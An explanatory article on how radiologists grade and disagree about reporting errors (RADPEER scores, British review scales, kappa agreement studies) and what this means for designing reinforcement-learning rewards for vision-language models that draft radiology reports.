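# Lessons from radiology error grading for rewarding vision-language models in medicine

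## Radiology reports and the models that write them

A radiology report is a radiologist's written interpretation of a medical image, such as an X-ray or a CT scan. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, can now draft these reports, and some hospitals use the drafts. Developers evaluate the models, and increasingly train them, with automatic scores that compare a model's report with a radiologist's. Radiologists have graded each other's mistakes by severity for more than twenty years and have measured how often they disagree about the grades. Their experience is directly relevant to deciding what a model should be rewarded for, though parts of it are discouraging.

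### What a report contains and who acts on it

According to Anesthesia Coding Alert's *ACR Lists Components of Formal Reports*, the American College of Radiology's guidelines divide a report into identifying details, clinical information, a body and an impression. The clinical information includes the indication, which is the reason for the scan, such as "sudden chest pain". The body contains the findings, each a single observation about the image. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026) gives the example "There is a small right pleural effusion; the heart size is normal" (a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung). The impression is the short diagnostic conclusion, here "Small right pleural effusion; no other acute abnormality".

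The indication changes how a radiologist reads. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) says that a well-defined clinical question may allow the radiologist to offer a few likely diagnoses instead of a textbook list. The gain in accuracy may be modest, though. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a 1997 experiment in which five experienced radiologists read plain X-rays without clinical information and then, five months later, with it. Their mean accuracy rose from 77% to 80%.

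The doctor who ordered the scan acts on the report. Brady points out that in the great majority of cases, the report is the radiologist's only chance to communicate with that doctor. Unclear writing can therefore fail the patient even when the radiologist's observation is correct. Patients now read nearly half of all reports before the ordering doctor does, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026).

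### Why two competent readers differ

Brady describes a report as an opinion, reached by weighing evidence that is often incomplete, and two careful radiologists can weigh it differently. "Discrepancy" is the neutral term for a difference between two readings of the same images. Brady reserves "error" for a reading that departs substantially from what a consensus of peers would accept. This definition is still loose because it makes the peers the standard, and surgery or an autopsy only occasionally shows who was right.

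Radiologists are usually estimated to make errors in 3–5% of studies in daily work, but closer review finds more. In one experiment that Brady cites, three experienced abdominal radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread 60 CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had reported half of the scans themselves. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%.

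Most errors, 60–80% by Brady's account, are perceptual, meaning the abnormality is visible in retrospect but the radiologist did not notice it. The rest are cognitive errors, in which the radiologist saw something but misjudged what it was or how much it mattered. A radiologist who has found one abnormality tends to stop looking for others, a habit that accounted for 22% of 1,269 errors reviewed at a US Army medical centre. The wording of the request can also bias the interpretation. If it suggests Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the bowel) in a young patient, the radiologist may attribute a bowel mass to Crohn's and discount cancer. Fatigue and interruptions also contribute to errors.

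Models are usually judged against a reference report, which is the radiologist's own report on the same images. A reference report has every weakness described above, and it can also be extremely short. In an emergency department comparison, *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, the radiologists' reports had a median length of 5 words, while those from one of the models, MedGemma, had a median of 275. A finding that a 5-word report leaves out may still have been present in the image.

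### How a model learns to write reports

Training usually starts from a general-purpose VLM and has two main stages. The first is supervised training on pairs of images and texts. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, used more than a million such pairs to build a new version of RadVLM, a chest X-ray model. Some of the texts were reports and others were exercises in classifying or locating abnormalities. For a report, the model receives the image and the words so far, and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Training then adjusts the model so that the word the radiologist actually wrote becomes more probable. In symbols, for a report with words w₁, w₂, and so on, training minimises

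−Σₜ log p(wₜ | image, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be parts of words. The sum doesn't depend on what a word means for the patient. The "no" in "no pneumothorax" and the "is" in "heart size is normal" each contribute one term. Gundersen and colleagues themselves note that the objective takes no account of whether the report is clinically useful. A model can therefore become very good at the routine phrases that fill most reports and still be unreliable on the few words that decide treatment.

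The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained to increase a number called the reward. The common method in recent work on radiology reports is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and for each image it runs like this:

1. The model writes several different reports, with some randomness in the choice of words. Gundersen and colleagues used eight.
2. A program compares each report with the reference report and gives it a reward, r.
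3. The program works out how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, typically as (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the reports with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A small penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

GRPO uses the group's own average, so it needs no second model to estimate how good a typical report would be. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) notes this as an advantage over older methods. Some developers add a step between the two stages. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model learns from worked examples to go through the X-ray region by region, marking each region with a box, before it starts reinforcement learning.

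In experiments by Gundersen and colleagues, the second stage raised the model's agreement with the reference reports on a standard list of chest findings from 49.0 to 57.0 out of 100. A separate error-counting score, not used in the reward, rose from 29.1 to 32.7.

It also takes a lot of grading. Their run covered about 154,000 prompts with eight reports each, or some 1.2 million in total. A radiologist spending a minute on each report would need about 20,000 hours to grade them all. A program does the grading instead, so training gives the model no incentive to learn whatever the program overlooks. *SDR* (2026), which proposes one such reward, acknowledges that how to reward or penalise a generated report is still an open design question.

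### A fluent report that misses the point

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. In a tension pneumothorax the air is trapped under pressure, squeezes the heart and lungs, and kills the patient if nobody releases it. Suppose an X-ray shows one, and consider three invented reports:

- **Reference:** "Large left tension pneumothorax with shift of the mediastinum to the right. The heart size is normal. The right lung is clear. No pleural effusion. No acute bony abnormality."
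- **Fluent:** "The heart size is normal. The right lung is clear. No pleural effusion. No acute bony abnormality."
- **Clumsy:** "Tension pneumothorax on left, big, pushing heart and midline over. Needs drain now. Rest looks ok."

(The mediastinum is the heart and the other tissue between the lungs.) Any doctor would rather receive the clumsy report. A word-overlap score is twice the number of words a report shares with the reference, divided by the total number of words in the two texts. All 17 words of the fluent report occur in the 29-word reference, so it scores 34/46, or 0.74. The clumsy report shares only 4 of its 16 words and scores 8/45, or 0.18. If both were in the same group of eight, the fluent report would probably score above the average and the clumsy one below it, and training would push the model towards leaving out the pneumothorax.

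Counting facts instead of words narrows the gap, but the fluent report still scores higher. The reference contains six statements, about the pneumothorax, the shift, the heart, the right lung, the absent effusion and the bones. The fluent report has four of them and the clumsy one has two, if "rest looks ok" gets no credit. For the clumsy report to score higher, the pneumothorax has to count for more than three routine statements combined. Any score that gets this case right must include a judgement about how much each finding matters, and radiologists know from long experience that such judgements are hard to make consistently.

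The gap between fluency and accuracy is measurable. Alzughaibi ran an earlier release of RadVLM on 3,000 public chest X-rays. The model's impressions were easier to read than the radiologists', at about a twelfth-grade level compared with a fifteenth, but its findings matched the facts in the reference reports poorly. The average score was 0.25, on a scale where a faithful report could reach perhaps 0.7 or 0.8. Impressions that more closely resembled the radiologist's tended to come with only slightly more accurate findings. Going by Alzughaibi's coefficients, a rise of one standard deviation in resemblance went with a rise of about 0.03 in the factual score. Alzughaibi tested one model on one dataset and warns against generalising from the results.

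*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) used live hospital data to test whether a model's drafts could flag urgent cases among 97,651 X-rays, without showing the alerts to clinicians. The system flagged 24 of the 33 unexpected pneumothoraxes that radiologists had found serious enough to notify the clinical team. For the other nine, the drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain, so these were mostly hard cases, unlike the dramatic one in the example. Still, the next reader could not tell from a fluent, unqualified denial that the case was hard.

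### Invented findings, missed findings and attribute errors

A **missed finding** is present in the images but absent from the report. It is also called an omission or, when a radiologist makes the error, under-reading. The nine drafts above and the fluent report are examples.

An **invented finding** is in the report but not in the images. Papers on language models tend to call this a "hallucination", and radiologists call it an "overcall". The emergency department comparison includes a 35-year-old man with chest discomfort whose CT scan showed fluid around the heart and the left lung. One model, MedVersa, correctly described the signs of this on the X-ray but also reported a pneumothorax that was not there. Another, Lingshu, compared the X-ray with an earlier one, and the study marked those statements as hallucination.

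An **attribute error** gets the finding right but its side, size or degree of certainty wrong. It can do as much damage as the other two types of error. Alzughaibi notes that a report that puts a pneumothorax on the wrong side can lead a doctor to intervene on the wrong side of the chest. A word-overlap metric counts this mistake as one wrong word.

The boundaries between missed findings, invented findings and attribute errors depend partly on convention. A right-sided pneumothorax reported on the left can be counted as one attribute error, or as one missed finding plus one invented finding, so the choice changes any score based on the number of errors.

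Invented findings are also hard to score automatically because they are defined by reference to the images, while an automatic score normally has only the reference report. If the model reports something the radiologist missed, the score will treat a correct finding as an invented one. This is probably not rare. In a company announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the developer Harrison.ai reports an internal test on 14 kinds of urgent or otherwise actionable finding. The model's draft included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist missed when working alone. Even if the true figure is much lower, a model trained against those radiologists' reports would lose reward for some of its most useful sentences.

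### Where the models stand in late 2026

Report-writing models are used clinically to draft reports, which a radiologist then checks, edits and signs. At the 12-hospital system that Huang and colleagues studied, the draft was ready within seconds of the scan. Radiologists who used it averaged 160 seconds per report, down from 189, and peer review of a sample found no change in accuracy. In an interview for *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, put the efficiency gain from drafts at 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, based on eight million reports.

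South Korea approved M4CXR, which drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, as a medical device in June 2026 (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*). Korean specialists had been more cautious. In 2025, the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology had 20 of its specialists try two drafting tools on 60 X-rays, according to a summary by the blogger jryoungw, *AI 기반 판독문 생성*. They reached a positive consensus only for health screening, and only with a radiologist validating every report.

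In the United States, Harrison.ai's drafting software and a rival, Aidoc's First Read, both hold the Food and Drug Administration's Breakthrough designation. This speeds up review but does not permit sale, and both products remain investigational. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a preliminary study of more than 20,000 cases, released by Aidoc. Specialists graded the reports without knowing which had started from a draft, using a scale adapted from RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review programme. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with drafts and 4.4% of those written without. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

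## How radiologists grade errors by severity

The American College of Radiology started RADPEER, the source of the scale in the Aidoc study, in 2002 so that radiologists could check one another's reports during their ordinary workday. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, later reported that more than 17,000 physicians and 1,100 groups were using it. A RADPEER score combines a judgement about the radiologist with a judgement about the patient, so anyone building a training reward from these scores has to separate the two first.

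### How an old report comes up for review

Suppose a patient with suspected kidney stones has a CT urogram, a scan of the urinary tract that also takes in the pancreas. The radiologist reports a stone and calls the pancreas normal. A year later the patient has another abdominal CT, which shows a mass in the tail of the pancreas. The radiologist reading it, a colleague of the first, opens the old scan for comparison and can make out the same mass there, faint and 1.5 cm across. The patient is invented, but the faint mass is one of the College's own examples. RADPEER deals with it in four steps:

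1. The second radiologist forms an opinion of the old report simply by doing the new one. Under the rules in the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER*, that opinion counts as a peer review once the radiologist scores it, and nobody has to read the scan again. Some reporting software also prompts for a score. According to Microsoft's *Peer Review*, its PowerScribe One program can do this when a different radiologist signed the old report, the patient and site are the same, the type of scan matches or is related, and the report is not too old (12 years by default).
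2. The second radiologist picks a score. In PowerScribe this means choosing one of four ratings and, where it applies, ticking a separate box for "likely to be clinically significant", as Microsoft's *Peer review* explains.
3. The system holds back any score of 2b or above until the department's chair or quality committee has looked at the case. The committee can change the score. The American College of Radiology's *RADPEER User Instructions* tell each practice to set up a procedure for this.
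4. The department sends its scores to the College in batches. It can then print summaries for each radiologist, broken down by type of scan and part of the body.

The second radiologist has seen the first report and knows from the new scan that the mass is real.

### What the scores mean

The 2002 scale had four scores. A 1 meant agreement, and 2, 3 and 4 marked misses that were progressively harder to excuse. Reviewers could record how excusable a miss was, but not whether it mattered to the patient. The 2009 revision added that information with the letters "a", for a discrepancy unlikely to be clinically significant, and "b", for one likely to be.

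It left a very fine distinction at the top of the scale. In the 2009 wording, which the blog post *Peer Review in Radiology (2)* (2009) reproduces, a 3 was for an interpretation that radiologists should make "most of the time" and a 4 for one they should make "almost every time". A reviewer could hardly know which applied to a particular scan without showing it to dozens of colleagues. The 2016 revision dropped the 4, which left five grades:

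| Score | Meaning | One of the College's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreement | None needed |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to be clinically significant | A 5 mm pneumothorax at the top of the lung, on an overexposed portable X-ray taken after doctors placed a line in a vein under the collarbone |
| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to be clinically significant | A subtle 1.5 cm mass in the tail of the pancreas |
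| 3a | Should be made most of the time, unlikely to be clinically significant | A 2 cm bone cyst on an MRI scan of the knee |
| 3b | Should be made most of the time, likely to be clinically significant | A skin fold read as a pneumothorax in a newborn, who then received a chest tube |

The newborn's case is an overcall, meaning a reported finding that does not exist. A fold of skin can cast a line on an X-ray that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung, and here the doctors put a tube through the baby's chest wall to drain air that was not there. Only two of the College's 29 examples are clearly overcalls, though both carry a "b".

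The number reflects blame, based on whether a competent radiologist would ordinarily have got the case right, and the letter reflects harm. The scores 1, 2a, 2b, 3a and 3b are therefore not in order of rising severity. Missing the pancreatic mass (2b) may deprive the patient of the chance of a cure, while missing the bone cyst (3a) probably does no harm, even though most radiologists would have seen it. In the list, a small subdural haematoma (a bleed beneath the brain's outer membrane) is a 2b when it lies around the tentorium, where it is hard to spot, and a 3b otherwise.

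The RADPEER number is easily mistaken for a measure of harm, and some published results treat it as one. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* covers 29,044 RADPEER reviews at a large private practice, scored on the older four-point scale, and counts every 3 or 4 as a "clinically significant discrepancy". By that rule, a missed bone cyst is clinically significant, but a missed early cancer that was hard to see is not. The College's rule for holding scores back avoids this problem by sending a case to a committee if the miss was hard to excuse or mattered to the patient. Only a 2a discrepancy goes through without committee review.

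The letter has only two values, too few to distinguish a torn knee cartilage from an early lung cancer. It also depends on the patient, not just the finding. The College grades missed free air in the abdomen as 3a when the patient had abdominal surgery the day before, because surgery lets air in. In a patient who has had no operation, the same air can mean a perforated bowel. A developer who assigns each finding a fixed severity by name will get cases like this wrong.

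The American College of Radiology's specification for uploading scores has a separate yes-or-no field for clinical significance, and the system enters "no" if the reviewer leaves it blank. PowerScribe's tick box has a similar weakness, since an unticked box could mean that the reviewer judged the discrepancy harmless or was in a hurry. When such records are used to train a model, an "a" should therefore count as weaker evidence than a "b".

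### Why a reward should follow the letter

A VLM being trained by reinforcement learning to report the CT urogram might write one draft that mentions the kidney stone but misses the pancreatic mass. Another draft might mention the mass but miss the stone, which is 5 mm across and isn't blocking anything. The College lists a miss of such a stone as 3a. If a developer converts the five grades into penalties of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the draft that missed the mass will lose 2 points and the draft that missed the stone will lose 3. Training will then push the model towards reporting harmless stones at the expense of possible cancers.

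If the penalty depends only on the letter, with 1 point for an "a" and 10 for a "b", the draft that missed the mass loses 10 points and the other loses 1, so training correctly favors the other draft. The figures 1 and 10 are arbitrary, and choosing better ones is hard, but almost any choice that penalizes a "b" more than an "a" would get this case right.

Peer review is right to consider blame, because a department that records each radiologist's mistakes owes them some allowance for those anyone might have made. Grading a model requires no such allowance, and a miss harms the patient equally whether it was excusable or careless.

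GRPO, the training method described earlier, removes much of the apparent unfairness of penalising a model heavily for very hard cases, because it compares each draft with the average of its group. If all eight drafts miss the mass, all eight lose the same 10 points and the miss has no effect on training. If one draft finds it, that draft scores well above the average, and a smaller penalty for hard cases would only shrink its lead. Because the successful draft could be a lucky guess, the reward also has to penalise the model for reporting nonexistent pancreatic masses on other patients' scans.

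One could argue for penalising subtle misses more than obvious ones. By the College's definitions, the radiologist who checks the draft should usually notice an obvious miss but would not ordinarily notice a subtle one. Suppose, for illustration, that the check catches 90% of obvious omissions and 30% of subtle ones. Then 10 of every 100 obvious omissions would reach the signed report, compared with 70 of every 100 subtle ones. If the consequences are otherwise equal, subtle misses would do more damage, even though they are more excusable and RADPEER scores them as less serious.

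The number could still help developers choose training cases. Some findings are so faint that they are recorded only because a later scan revealed them. A model that loses reward for missing such findings may learn to guess, so a developer might leave these cases out of training.

### The same miss on other scales

In 2007 Britain's Royal College of Radiologists suggested a simpler scale for scoring the discrepancies that departments discussed at meetings: 0 (no error), 1 (minor error), 2 (moderate error) or 3 (major error). The scale has no letter, so the reviewer has to combine blame and harm in one number. For the pancreatic mass, a reviewer thinking about the cancer would give a 3, while a reviewer thinking about how faint the mass was might give a 1 or even a 0. The scale allows either judgment. The College's *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026), a consultation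 draft, would forbid scoring at these meetings.

A scale with more classes is not necessarily better. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) describes a programme in which experienced academic radiologists re-examined other practices' work using six classes: 0 for a minor incidental finding, 1 for missing a diagnosis that nobody would expect a general radiologist to make, 2 for a subtle miss with no impact on care, 3 for a miss of an apparent finding, 4 for a gross error and 5 for overdiagnosis. The pancreatic mass is subtle and does affect care, so it fits neither 2 nor 3. Class 1 comes closest, but it doesn't indicate harm. Averaging the scores would also be misleading, because every invented finding, however trivial, would score 5 and count as worse than a gross error.

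British practice has a cleaner way of separating the two judgements, though it serves a legal purpose. Hospitals in England must tell patients when an error has harmed them. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Professional duty of candour* (2022) therefore asks first whether a discrepancy was an error, meaning that the report fell short of what one could reasonably expect given the information available at the time. Only then does it ask whether the error led to harm. Two of its worked cases come out in opposite ways:

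- An 80-year-old man had a 5 cm lung mass. A CT scan from five years earlier showed a 7 mm nodule in the same place, which the report had not mentioned. All the reviewing radiologists saw the nodule and agreed that the report should have included it, so this was an error. A respiratory physician then judged that it had done no harm, because the man's other illnesses would have ruled out radical treatment even five years earlier.
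- A man with kidney cancer asked how long he had had the tumour. A scan done 20 months earlier, without contrast dye, showed a slight bulge in the outline of the kidney. The reviewers decided that the original report had been reasonable and that there had been no error, whatever the delay may have cost him.

A reward that copied this process would deduct nothing for the kidney tumour. Allowing for what was reasonable at the time makes sense when deciding what a hospital owes a patient, which is what this process is for, but much less sense when teaching a model what to look for. In the nodule case, radiologists looking at the scans would naturally have assumed harm, and it took a doctor who knew about the man's other illnesses to rule it out. The Royal College of Radiologists advises against judging harm from the radiology department's information alone. A RADPEER reviewer often has little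 else, and a program that compares two reports has even less, so it can at best estimate the harm that such an error would usually do.

Here is how the pancreatic mass fares on each scale:

| Scale | Grade | What happens to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| RADPEER, 2002 | 2 | Not recorded |
| RADPEER, since 2016 | 2b | Recorded as likely, with no indication of how much |
| British scale, 2007 | Anything from 0 to 3 | Mixed with blame in one number |
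| External peer review | Probably 1 | Not recorded |
| British candour process | Probably a discrepancy but not an error | Not considered, because there was no error |

### Classifying errors by cause

Some schemes record why an error happened instead of how bad it was. RADPEER does this in a small way by letting the reviewer add a code to scores from 2b to 3b for perception, interpretation (a cognitive error, in Brady's terms) or communication (the radiologist understood the finding but did not get it across). The pancreatic mass would be a perception error. Older research schemes are more detailed. Brady describes one from 1992, based on 182 cases from a teaching hospital's problem conferences. Most of the errors were either missed abnormalities or faulty reasoning, which included over-reading. Complacency, lack of knowledge and poor communication each caused fewer.

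These codes give little guidance on what to fix. *Fundamentals of Diagnostic Error in Imaging* (Itri, Tappouni and colleagues, 2018) describes a radiologist who missed a blood clot in a leg vein on an abdominal CT. The patient went home and came back two days later with a clot in the lung. The hospital's safety committee heard that the radiologist "just didn't see" the first clot. But he was covering two hospitals, and a phone call from the emergency department had interrupted his search. The request mentioned pain in the upper abdomen, which drew his attention to the liver. The clot was visible only on the last few images. His report started from a prefilled template, so it read as though he had checked the blood vessels.

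The problem with the template also applies to VLMs, which can fill a report with routine phrases that nobody has checked against the image. When a model's report omits a finding, the text alone does not show whether the model failed to detect it or detected it and wrote the usual sentence anyway. A developer can test this by asking the model directly about the same image, for example whether the pancreas contains a mass. If it answers correctly, the problem is probably in how it writes reports. A severity grade can set the size of the penalty, but a developer needs this sort of test to find out which part of the model to fix.

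### How often radiologists disagree

Studies that look back at old scans find far more errors than the 3–5% usually estimated for daily work. Brady cites an average of about 30%. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a similar range for discrepancies, 3–30%, which reflects how researchers look for errors more than how good radiologists are. With around 100,000 scans a day in the UK, that range would mean 3,000 to 30,000 discrepancies daily.

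The rate of misses a study finds depends on which scans the researchers choose and what the reviewers know. Looking back at patients who turned out to have cancer will reveal more misses than checking scans at random. Brady lists a 1993 study of women whose breast cancer had been detected by a mammogram. Reviewers who did not know the outcome found signs of cancer in 41% of the women's earlier mammograms, while reviewers who did know found them in 75%. The images were the same, so hindsight alone nearly doubled the apparent rate of misses. A RADPEER reviewer who has just seen the mass on a newer scan has the same benefit of hindsight.

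The discrepancy rate also depends on who the second reader is. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 studies in which a second radiologist reread scans, and found discrepancy rates from 0.4% to 22%. Neuroradiologists at one institution found clinically significant discrepancies in 2% of each other's scans, while specialist neuroradiologists elsewhere, giving second opinions on brain and spine scans, found major discrepancies in 13%. The 22% came from a children's hospital rereading scans of patients referred to it, whose cases were probably harder than average. But specialists do not always find more discrepancies. The 0.4% also came from specialists, who reread 1,081 emergency head CTs, and it counts only clinically significant errors.

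Experience makes a smaller difference. In a British study of urgent abdominal CT, cited in a Royal College of Radiologists audit guide, trainees had major discrepancies in 4.6% of cases and consultants in 3.1%.

The reported error rate can change by a factor of ten or more depending on what counts as a discrepancy. In one of the studies that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, a second reader disagreed with something in 30% of 512 CT reports on injured patients, but the disagreement changed the patient's care in only 2.3%.

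Routine peer review produces the lowest error rates. In the private practice with 29,044 RADPEER reviews, radiologists disagreed with the earlier report in 0.69% of cases and gave a score of 3 or 4 in 0.42%. In a smaller pilot, *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, reviewers agreed with the original reports on all 385 mammograms. The outside experts in *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* also reviewed randomly selected cases, 200 to 300 for each radiologist, but found apparent misses or gross errors in 3.5%, about eight times the private practice's rate of 3s and 4s. Rates for individual radiologists ranged from under 1% to over 7%. The comparison is rough because the scales and the mix of scans differed, but it's more likely that colleagues were lenient when scoring each other than that the private practice was eight times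 better.

Routine peer review yields few graded errors for training a model. The 29,044 reviews contain only about 200 discrepancies, and missed diagnoses caused three-quarters of them, which leaves around 50 cases for everything else, including invented findings. The error rates are also poor benchmarks. A model's error rate of 4% is comparable to a radiologist's rate of 3–5% only if the same readers reviewed both sets of reports under the same conditions.

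## How far readers agree on findings and on grades

Two radiologists reviewing the same old scan can disagree about a finding, such as whether the scan shows a mass in the pancreas. If they agree that it does, they can still disagree about the grade, which is how much it matters that the original report left the mass out. Both kinds of disagreement affect a severity-weighted reward, because the developer needs a reference report for what the image shows and a weight for each mistake. Agreement on findings ranges from near-perfect to almost none, depending on the finding. Two studies that asked many radiologists to grade the same discrepancies found agreement only slightly better than chance.

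### Measuring agreement with kappa

If two radiologists both call nearly every X-ray normal, they will agree most of the time even if neither looks carefully. Researchers therefore usually report kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own proportion of each answer but assigned the answers to cases at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

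Suppose two radiologists check 100 X-rays for a pleural effusion, first at a hospital where effusions are common and then at one where they are rare (the numbers are invented):

| | Effusions common | Effusions rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both report an effusion | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first reports one | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second reports one | 5 | 5 |
| Neither reports one | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement, pₒ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
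| Chance agreement, pₑ | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 |
| κ | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The two radiologists agree on 90 of 100 X-rays at each hospital, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, falls by almost half at the second. Each radiologist there answers "no effusion" 90 times, and two people giving that many "no effusion" answers at random would match on 82 X-rays on average. The radiologists therefore agree on 8 more X-rays than expected by chance, out of a possible 18.

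The lower kappa at the second hospital reflects some real disagreement. Of the 15 X-rays there on which at least one radiologist saw an effusion, both saw it on only 5, compared with 45 of 55 at the first hospital. Still, the two kappas are not directly comparable, because the samples had very different mixes of cases.

The same thing happens with real readers. In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* (2026), readers of 240 chest X-rays agreed 88% of the time on whether the X-ray was normal and 86% of the time on whether the lung tissue was normal. But kappa was lower for the first question (0.59) than for the second (0.70). These figures imply that chance would have produced about 70% agreement on the first question and 54% on the second.

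Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two readers. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so "uncertain" against "present" counts as a smaller disagreement than "absent" against "present".

### What the image shows

Most studies of agreement take radiologists out of their normal work. In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (2015), Guérin, Jamali and colleagues avoided this by putting 119 scans back into the next day's list at a Montreal hospital. A second neuroradiologist then read each scan as a new case, without access to the first report. The eight readers knew a study was under way but could not tell which patients were in it.

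Kappa between readers was 0.86 for whether a scan showed anything clinically pertinent and 0.59 for incidental findings, such as chronic sinusitis or small old strokes. The expected discrepancy rate was about 5%, but in 15% of cases one report contained a pertinent finding that the other lacked, or the two contradicted each other about a lesion's course. In another 9%, the reports described the same finding but differed on its location or severity. The remaining 76% of pairs matched.

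A kappa of 0.86 and a match rate of 76% are compatible because kappa here measured only agreement on whether each report had any pertinent finding. Twelve of the 18 more serious disagreements involved patients who had come for follow-up, and the radiologists often differed on whether a known tumour or bleed had changed. If one report describes a meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining) as growing and the other describes it as stable, both count as positive. An automatic score that only checks whether listed findings are present or absent would also miss this disagreement, which could determine whether the patient has surgery.

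Guérin and colleagues think that blinding is the main reason they found so many discrepancies. They cite a meta-analysis in which second readers found major discrepancies in 2.0% of CT scans when they could see the first report and 12.1% when they could not. The second figure is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 4.4% to 29.4%), but the direction of the difference matters for collecting data on models. A radiologist who checks a model's draft with the draft on screen will probably find less wrong with it than one who reads the scan first. Guérin and colleagues also caution that some discrepancies only reflect different judgements about whether to mention a doubtful or incidental finding. Most of the discrepancies they found had little effect on care.

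For chest X-rays, which most report-writing models read, two large datasets from 2026 give very different numbers. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge without the reports or any clinical history. Two radiologists did the same for 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, instead recorded 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries talking through chest X-rays, and 22,712 of the images had at least two readers. Kappas for three findings that both teams covered were:

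| Finding | CheXthought | Cambridge | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Lung opacity (an abnormally white area) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

The CheXthought readers had some clinical context for about 82% of the images, and the Cambridge readers had none. The Cambridge readers could also answer "uncertain", and the two teams used different versions of kappa on differently chosen images. So it's hard to say how much of the gap for atelectasis comes from the readers themselves. Effusion has the highest agreement in every column, though, and no column supports treating all findings as equally certain.

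The rest of the CheXthought list runs from 0.92 for pneumothorax down to 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.23 for "pleural other", a catch-all for thickening, plaques and scarring around the lung. Sharma and colleagues blame vague labels more than rare findings. Fractures were rare too, but a break in a bone is a fairly definite thing to see, and kappa for fractures was 0.70. Pneumonia is a diagnosis that a radiologist infers partly from the patient's symptoms, and the same pattern shows up with tuberculosis in children. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* (2025), agreement on whether an X-ray was consistent with tuberculosis was about 0.3, against more than 0.6 for whether it showed alveolar opacity, a white patch where something has filled the air spaces. (These are intraclass correlations, which are read on much the same scale as kappa.)

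Specialists may agree more closely. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), 17 chest radiologists checked 1,000 X-rays, with three radiologists assigned to each image. Kappa was about 0.75 or higher for most findings; the exception was airspace opacity, at 0.48. But the radiologists started from a list of findings that a language model had extracted from the original report, which would make their answers more alike. Wei and colleagues also compared each radiologist's answers with a majority vote that included those same answers, which raises kappa further.

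Readers can agree with each other and still be wrong. The CheXthought readers agreed almost perfectly about pneumothorax, but they mentioned it in only 55% of the cases where the original report did. They may all have missed the same small pneumothoraces, or the original radiologist may have had information they lacked, and kappa can't be used to tell which.

Developers who train models on reports have a further problem, because a report and its image can disagree. Fytas and colleagues had their two Cambridge radiologists label the written reports as well, without the images. The radiologists agreed very well on what the reports said, with kappas from 0.80 to 0.94. But when Fytas and colleagues compared those labels with the final labels from the images, kappa was only about 0.55 for effusion and 0.22 for consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus). Across 12 abnormalities, the report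 labels were negative for 59% of the findings that readers had marked on the images, and the image labels were negative for 40% of the findings in the reports.

Some of this is legitimate, since the reporting radiologist knew why the patient had come. Even so, a program can compare two texts very consistently and still reward a model for matching a report that other radiologists would not have written. The choice of report section also matters. In the MIMIC-CXR reports, labels from the findings section and labels from the impression agreed with an average kappa of only 0.31, although the same radiologist had written both sections.

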